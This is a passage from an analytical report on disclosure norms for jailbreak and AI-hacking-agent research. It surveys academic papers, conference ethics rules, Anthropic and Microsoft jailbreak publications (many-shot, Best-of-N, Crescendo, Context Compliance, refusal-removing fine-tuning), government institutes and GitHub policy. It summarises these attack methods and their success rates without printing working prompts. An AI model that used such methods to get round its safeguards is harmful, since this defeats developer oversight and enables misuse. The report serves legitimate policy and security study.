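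Happe and Cito studied a narrower group of 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. Each presents an AI agent that can break into computer systems on its own, rather than a jailbreak. They found 35 through a database of published work and 19 preprints by following citations of two early papers. They scored each paper on 11 points drawn from the 2026 conference rules and the Menlo Report, a widely used guide to ethics in computer research. Two language models also scored the papers, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

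One review found that 31 papers (57%) recognized that someone could misuse their tool, but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete step to prevent it. Steps that counted included restricting access, disclosing a flaw and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Far more papers (91%) described at least one safeguard for their own test environment, such as running the agent on an isolated machine.

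Half of the papers released something an attacker could use directly. Twenty-one published their code, and another six printed offensive prompts without the full code. Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% acknowledged the danger of misuse, compared with 44% of the others.

The gap is weak evidence that people who release their tools think harder about the risks. Only 4 of the 27 papers in the other group reported withholding or restricting the code for security reasons, and the remaining 23 didn't mention whether it was available. The comparison is therefore mostly between authors who released something and authors who never raised the subject, and it reveals very little about those who deliberately held back. The groups are also small. If release and recognition of misuse were unrelated, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten.

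In nine of the study's 54 papers, the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards so that it would carry out the hacking. None of the nine mentioned reporting this to the model's provider. Three papers mentioned contacting a provider about dangerous capabilities the researchers had seen, but not about a bypass. Only one paper revealed a new flaw in ordinary software, and its authors did tell the vendor.

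Researchers in this field seem to treat a jailbreak as a tool for running experiments, not as a flaw to fix. A conference rule on disclosing vulnerabilities is likely to miss these cases unless it explicitly covers jailbreaks, as Happe and Cito recommend.

Only 37% of the papers had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE Security and Privacy now require. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so these omissions don't show that the rules have failed. Preprints discussed ethics about 1.5 times as often as published papers did, although the difference could be due to chance. This sample shows no sign that ordinary peer review had been making authors discuss ethics more.

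### Why outsiders see so few decisions

In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the program committee may in rare situations reject a paper that grossly violates its code of ethics. When this has happened, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. The call doesn't identify the papers or say whether any described an attack.

NeurIPS's rules make it hard to trace attack papers that reviewers flag. The conference doesn't label these papers publicly. It publishes the ordinary reviews of accepted papers, but publishes their ethics reviews only if the authors agree. It keeps rejected papers private unless the authors opt to publish them. The public record therefore favors cases that authors are willing to disclose, and it may not show when an author removed attack code at a reviewer's request.

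A flag is only a suspicion, so making it public could harm an author who had done nothing wrong. A public label reading "flagged for misuse" would also point misusers to the papers most useful to them, which is the attention hazard that Nick Bostrom described.

But secrecy leaves authors and reviewers without precedents. If one committee decides that a template with a blank in it is too dangerous to publish, the next committee can't know that. Without naming anyone, conferences could publish how many attack papers reviewers flagged each year, how many authors withheld something as a result, and how many papers the chairs rejected. Researchers could also study ICLR, where the reviews of rejected papers are public, although the reviewers' final discussion is private.

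### Can the rules change what people release?

Critics of ethics statements say that authors will learn to write them by formula. ICML provides a stock statement that authors can copy word for word. It says that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." ICML intends this for papers with no unusual risks and warns authors that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper. Happe and Cito expect the security conferences to have the same problem, because authors can meet most of the new requirements by describing possible harm without doing anything to prevent it.

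An author can write that the benefits outweigh the risks about almost any attack. Conferences could make this stock claim less useful by asking for facts that are harder to be vague about, such as when the developer heard of the attack, whether it still works, what the authors withheld and who can get it. Wang and colleagues' appendices are useful because they give a date and an inventory of the release, which lets readers see how little protection the blanks provide.

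Timing is a more serious weakness, because NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all let authors post preprints before or during review. ICLR's authors submitted in mid-September 2026 and will get decisions on December 9, and attack code could spread widely in those 12 weeks. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication status after the conference, but that doesn't remove copies of the code.

Still, a conference has most of its influence before submission, when authors read the rules. If a paper can't get into USENIX Security without an account of its harms, the authors have to think about those harms while they can still change the release. Wang and colleagues contacted the four developers before submitting. They might have done so anyway, but a rule also pushes people who otherwise wouldn't. It doesn't affect hobbyists like Pliny or companies like Mindgard, who don't need a conference to accept their work.

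The last objection is that reviewers can't judge misuse. NeurIPS recruits ethics reviewers through an open sign-up form, gives each up to five papers, and scheduled the main round for two weeks in July. ACL recommends two to three weeks. ICML tries to match papers with experts, but it has no category specific to cyberattacks or biological weapons. The nearest are "Privacy and Security", with personal data as the example, and "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", with human rights and weapons as the examples. Anthropic and the US government couldn't agree on how dangerous the Fable 5 jailbreak was, even with access to the model and the report, so two volunteers are unlikely to judge such a risk better in two weeks.

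Reviewers could avoid part of this problem by checking the authors' evidence instead of estimating the danger themselves. They can ask for the developer's confirmation that it received the report, or for the result of an attempt to rebuild a redacted attack. A reviewer with no expertise in biology can tell whether a paper includes either.

Reviewers can't simply ask the developer, however, because NeurIPS and ICML forbid them to share a submission or use it for anything except the review. Lent and colleagues discuss a reviewer who learns from an anonymous paper that their own employer's software has a severe flaw. Telling the employer would protect its users but break confidentiality. If Docket's authors had told nobody, a reviewer who worked for the assistant's developer would have faced the same choice, and keeping quiet might have left the flaw open for months. Lent and colleagues suggest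 that the authors in their example could have prevented the dilemma by planning from the start to disclose the flaw. A conference could ensure this by requiring authors to notify the developer before they submit.

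## What laboratories, government institutes and code hosts have done

A developer whose own staff find a jailbreak doesn't need to report it outside the company, but still has to decide whether to warn competitors and how much to tell the public. Anthropic and Microsoft have both made these decisions openly several times.

### Attacks published in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) announced an attack on models that accept very long prompts. It worked on Anthropic's own models and on those of other companies. Before publishing, Anthropic shared the details in confidence with academics and competing developers, and it added some protections to its own products. It then published a paper explaining the method, and gave four reasons:

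- The attack was hard to fix, and more researchers would find a fix sooner.
- Anthropic wanted developers and researchers to get used to sharing jailbreaks openly with each other.
- The attack was simple and resembled earlier work, so someone else would probably find it soon.
- Models couldn't yet cause truly catastrophic harm, and Anthropic wanted to deal with jailbreaks before they could.

Anthropic could not easily give the last reason today. OpenAI, for example, now treats its GPT-5.6 models as able to help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

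Anthropic published a jailbreak method without a complete fix. When it trained a model to refuse the jailbreak prompts, longer ones still worked. Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. According to ITPro, the researchers thought it possible that the technique "cannot be fully mitigated".

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tested a version of the many-shot attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alone, it succeeded on only 6.3% of 159 harmful requests, but combining it with their own attack cut the number of tries per request needed to reach a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274.

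Anthropic helped fund the work behind the Best-of-N paper, and its employees advised the three lead researchers, who worked outside the company. The researchers put their code in a public repository. With up to 10,000 automated tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of those to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Defenders got something useful from this release that a list of prompts would not have given them. The success rate $A$ rose with the number of tries $N$ in a fairly regular way:

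$$-\log A \approx aN^{-b}$$

Here *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers estimated for each model. From the first 1,000 tries, they could predict the final success rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. A developer with the code can therefore estimate, without running the full attack, how often a better-funded attacker would succeed. When the researchers resent a successful text prompt, it worked only about 30% of the time.

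Microsoft's best-known attack is Crescendo, which works over several turns of conversation and first appeared in April 2024. Microsoft says it quickly shared the technical findings with other AI companies and left each to decide what to do. It also updated its own products, including its Copilot assistants. *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, describes a program that automates the attack and outperformed other leading jailbreaks by 29% to 61% on GPT-4. In its announcement, Microsoft also directed readers to PyRIT, its free toolkit for testing AI systems by attacking them.

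Developers did not quickly fix the underlying models after the warnings. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, had tried Crescendo by hand on the major models over the Christmas holidays. In June 2024, on The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 6.19.24* (2024), he said that "they all are still susceptible to this." Microsoft had protected its products partly with a filter that reads the whole conversation and can stop an attack even if the model would comply.

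In March 2025 Microsoft published *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, which introduced the Context Compliance Attack, and released a ready-made PyRIT module that runs it. The attack worked on most of the leading models Microsoft tested. The company said it was publishing to raise awareness and encourage safeguards, and it suggested two fixes for companies that host models. It acknowledged that the weakness would be hard to fix completely in open-weight models.

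Microsoft has also published attack strings. Its LLMail-Inject dataset contains prompt injections that people wrote for a public contest against a realistic email assistant, according to *AI Research*, Russinovich's list of his papers. Pliny wanted this kind of data from Anthropic's contest, but Microsoft's data was safer to share because its assistant was built for the contest.

### Microsoft's 2026 papers

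In February 2026 Microsoft held back the code for a new attack that uses further training to remove a model's refusals. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the attack on 15 open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In one set of tests, that model's rate of harmful answers rose from 13% to 93%, while its general abilities hardly changed.

The team shares the code only on request, for legitimate research, to reduce the risk of misuse. But the paper explains the procedure in enough detail that an experienced engineer could probably rebuild the code. Withholding it mainly stops less skilled people, who have the easier option of downloading a model whose refusals someone else has already removed.

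Russinovich and colleagues compared their method with public models of this kind. They scored each result by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of general ability the model kept:

$$\text{score} = \text{ASR} \times \frac{U_{\text{after}}}{U_{\text{before}}}$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate and *U* is the model's score on ordinary tasks. The paper's method averaged 81%, compared with 69% for the public models. The paper therefore offers a misuser a moderate improvement on what is already available, so it is fairly safe to publish, but withholding the code also achieves little.

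Microsoft (2026) said the paper was useful to companies that adapt open-weight models for their own use, and advised them to retest a model's safety after any further training, because even a small amount can weaken its refusals. Companies can follow that advice without the attack code.

Two later papers on Russinovich's list continue this work. *Fool's Gold*, from August 2026, presents a defense that makes a model give confident but false answers to harmful requests once someone has removed its refusals. *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, from September, reports that an unaligned model can get help with a harmful task from a well-defended one, even if the defended model refuses some requests. If this finding holds up, removing the refusals from a weak open-weight model is more dangerous than the model's own abilities suggest.

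### Do developers treat rivals' models differently?

| Attack | Models attacked | Warning to other developers | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, April 2024 | Anthropic's and competitors' | Yes, in confidence | A paper explaining the method |
| Crescendo, April 2024 | Several companies' | Yes | A paper, including a description of a program that automates the attack |
| Best-of-N, December 2024 | Anthropic's and competitors' | None mentioned in the main text | A paper, code and recorded requests |
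| Context Compliance, March 2025 | Microsoft's and competitors' | None mentioned in the announcement | An explanation and a ready-made module |
| GRP-Obliteration, February 2026 | Other companies' open-weight models | None mentioned in the main text | A paper, with code on request |

Developers seem to publish attacks on rivals' models about as freely as attacks on their own, usually because the same attack works on both. Microsoft's GRP-Obliteration is the exception, because all 15 of its targets came from other companies. Microsoft has open-weight models too, and had used one, Phi-4, as its example in the Context Compliance announcement. The team may have had a practical reason for leaving Microsoft's models out, but it doesn't give one in the main text.

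Microsoft also gains commercially from some of these papers. The Context Compliance announcement says that Copilot isn't vulnerable and that Microsoft's content filters can help protect models that are. Both claims may be accurate, but a company that sells filters has a reason to publicize attacks that its filters stop.

None of the five publications offered a complete fix for every affected model. In this respect, developers behave much like the academics who released GCG. The main difference is that developers can warn each other more easily. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an information-sharing agreement that covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, brokered by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They want the Forum to disclose how much its members use the agreement.

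This record includes only the attacks that developers chose to publish, so readers can't tell from it whether companies are equally open about their most embarrassing failures. If a company found a jailbreak that worked only on its own best model and couldn't fix it, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

### How developers answer outsiders

Developers respond less predictably to outsiders, and even the same company's response may vary. In June 2026, under heavy government pressure, Anthropic blocked the technique in the Amazon report with a new classifier, but it disputed Pliny's claim to have jailbroken the same model. That spring, it had given no meaningful feedback to the researchers behind the cipher attack.

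Being well known and having personal contacts helps an organization only up to a point. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that laboratories listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes, and don't promise to act on any particular finding.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. Google instead refers people to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they got no confirmation that anyone had received their report. They could also flag only individual answers, so a researcher who found a universal jailbreak would have no way to describe the method.

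Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, also excludes adversarial testing of models from its main reporting system. Anthropic asks people to send jailbreaks to a separate safety address, with enough detail to reproduce them. For ordinary security flaws, it promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules. It's unclear whether either promise covers jailbreaks.

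In the policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and to warn other companies, which is more generous than the confidentiality terms in its bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks. But Anthropic also asks researchers to tell nobody about a flaw until it gives written notice, and sets no deadline for that notice, so a researcher who followed the policy literally could wait indefinitely.

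Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this is because the government pressured Anthropic over cybersecurity, not because the risks differ in severity. They may be right, although the greater danger of biological jailbreaks could justify some extra secrecy until they are fixed.

When a published prompt stops working, outsiders can rarely tell whether the developer has repaired the weakness behind it or only blocked its exact wording. If Pliny's account of getting patched prompts to work again is right, at least some fixes have been narrow.

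In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Researchers who get no answer from a developer can now use it to report the flaw, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the tool depends on laboratories choosing to take part.

### What government institutes publish

The UK AI Security Institute tends to publish its results and general lessons, and it gives the working attacks to the developer. It explained its reasons most fully when it released part of Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Likewise, when it tested OpenAI's models, OpenAI received the jailbreaks and the public learned roughly how long they took to find.

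In the United States, NIST describes the main kinds of attack in a public guide. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests particular models, but the public learned of the center's favorable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic.

Government institutes have good reason not to publish jailbreaks that work. Developers give them access that other testers don't get, and would probably stop if the institutes posted the prompts. But an institute's independence is much less useful if the public hears its verdict from the company it tested. An institute could publish its own short verdict, and state how long its testers spent and what access they had, without helping anyone repeat the attack.

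### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Much of the code for published attacks is on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share software. GitHub's current approach to attack code goes back to an argument over Exchange, Microsoft's email server software.

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft released patches for a set of Exchange flaws known as ProxyLogon, which Chinese state-sponsored hackers were already exploiting. According to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021), about a week later a security researcher reverse-engineered the patches and uploaded a proof-of-concept exploit to GitHub. The code was gone within six hours. The researcher, Nguyen Jang, told CyberScoop that releasing it would prompt organizations to install the patch. GitHub said it recognized the educational value of such code but didn't allow "active" exploits.

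Some security professionals suspected that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had acted only because the target was a Microsoft product. According to SecurityWeek, they complained that similar exploits for other companies' software had stayed online. Microsoft had an obvious interest in the decision, whether or not the suspicion was correct.

GitHub proposed new rules in April 2021, asked for comments, and adopted a revised policy in June. SecurityWeek quotes GitHub as saying "we explicitly permit dual-use security technologies", including research on exploits. GitHub still forbids people to use the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. According to The Cyber Post, technical harm covers using up a system's resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service and data loss. GitHub asks researchers to provide a contact but doesn't require it.

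Under the revised policy, GitHub takes down exploit code only if it is directly part of an active attack campaign (The Hacker News, 2021). Attackers must be using that particular code or repository; attacks on the same flaw are no longer enough. Jang's code might therefore have stayed up, because the hackers had been exploiting the flaws before he wrote it.

GitHub wrote this policy for software exploits, and it doesn't fit jailbreaks well. The Docket code would probably be allowed, since posting it doesn't directly support any particular attack. If someone used Docket to get a chatbot to write a scam, the victims would lose money, which isn't on the policy's list of technical harms. Other rules might cover the scam, but the exploit policy gives GitHub little reason to remove the program.

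In practice, GitHub has tolerated well-known jailbreak research. GCG's code was still available there in April 2025, nearly two years after its release. Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, distributes PyRIT through the site, so a stricter rule would affect its own tools.

### Models with their refusals removed

Sites such as Hugging Face, where people share AI models, host models whose refusals have already been removed. A user who downloads one needs no jailbreak or attack code. These models are easy to get. For example, other people had already made and published the ones that Russinovich and colleagues used for comparison.

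A site that applied GitHub's 2021 test to these models would leave most of them online, because uploading one doesn't directly support a particular attack. A ban would make them harder for unskilled people to find, but it would do less to stop anyone able to train a model. It would also inconvenience researchers who use such models, for example to write test requests.

*Fool's Gold* suggests protecting the model before release, so that the host has less to police. If removing the refusals also made the harmful answers unreliable, the altered model would be much less useful for making a weapon. But the defense can't protect models that people have already downloaded, and its designer also helped develop GRP-Obliteration. Other researchers need to attack the defense before anyone relies on it, as the failures of the 12 defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* showed.

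### Which position fits the record

Partial release best describes what developers and institutes have done. They usually explain an attack publicly, and they often share more with the affected companies than with everyone else. Microsoft's PyRIT module is a clear case of full release, while the secrecy terms for weapons-related jailbreaks are stricter than many supporters of withholding want. GitHub mostly lets the person who uploads the code decide, which allows full release.

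Microsoft released a ready-made tool for an attack in 2025 and offered the code for another on request in 2026. This doesn't establish that developers are becoming more cautious, because the two attacks are very different, and the first was so simple that withholding the tool would have protected little.

Deciding whether to publish would be harder for a simple universal jailbreak of a leading model that its developer couldn't fully fix. Two of the reasons Anthropic gave in 2024 would still favor publication, because others would probably find the attack soon and more researchers might find a fix. But Anthropic also relied on models being too weak to cause a catastrophe. A developer that could no longer say so would have to weigh the two reasons for publishing against the risk of catastrophe.
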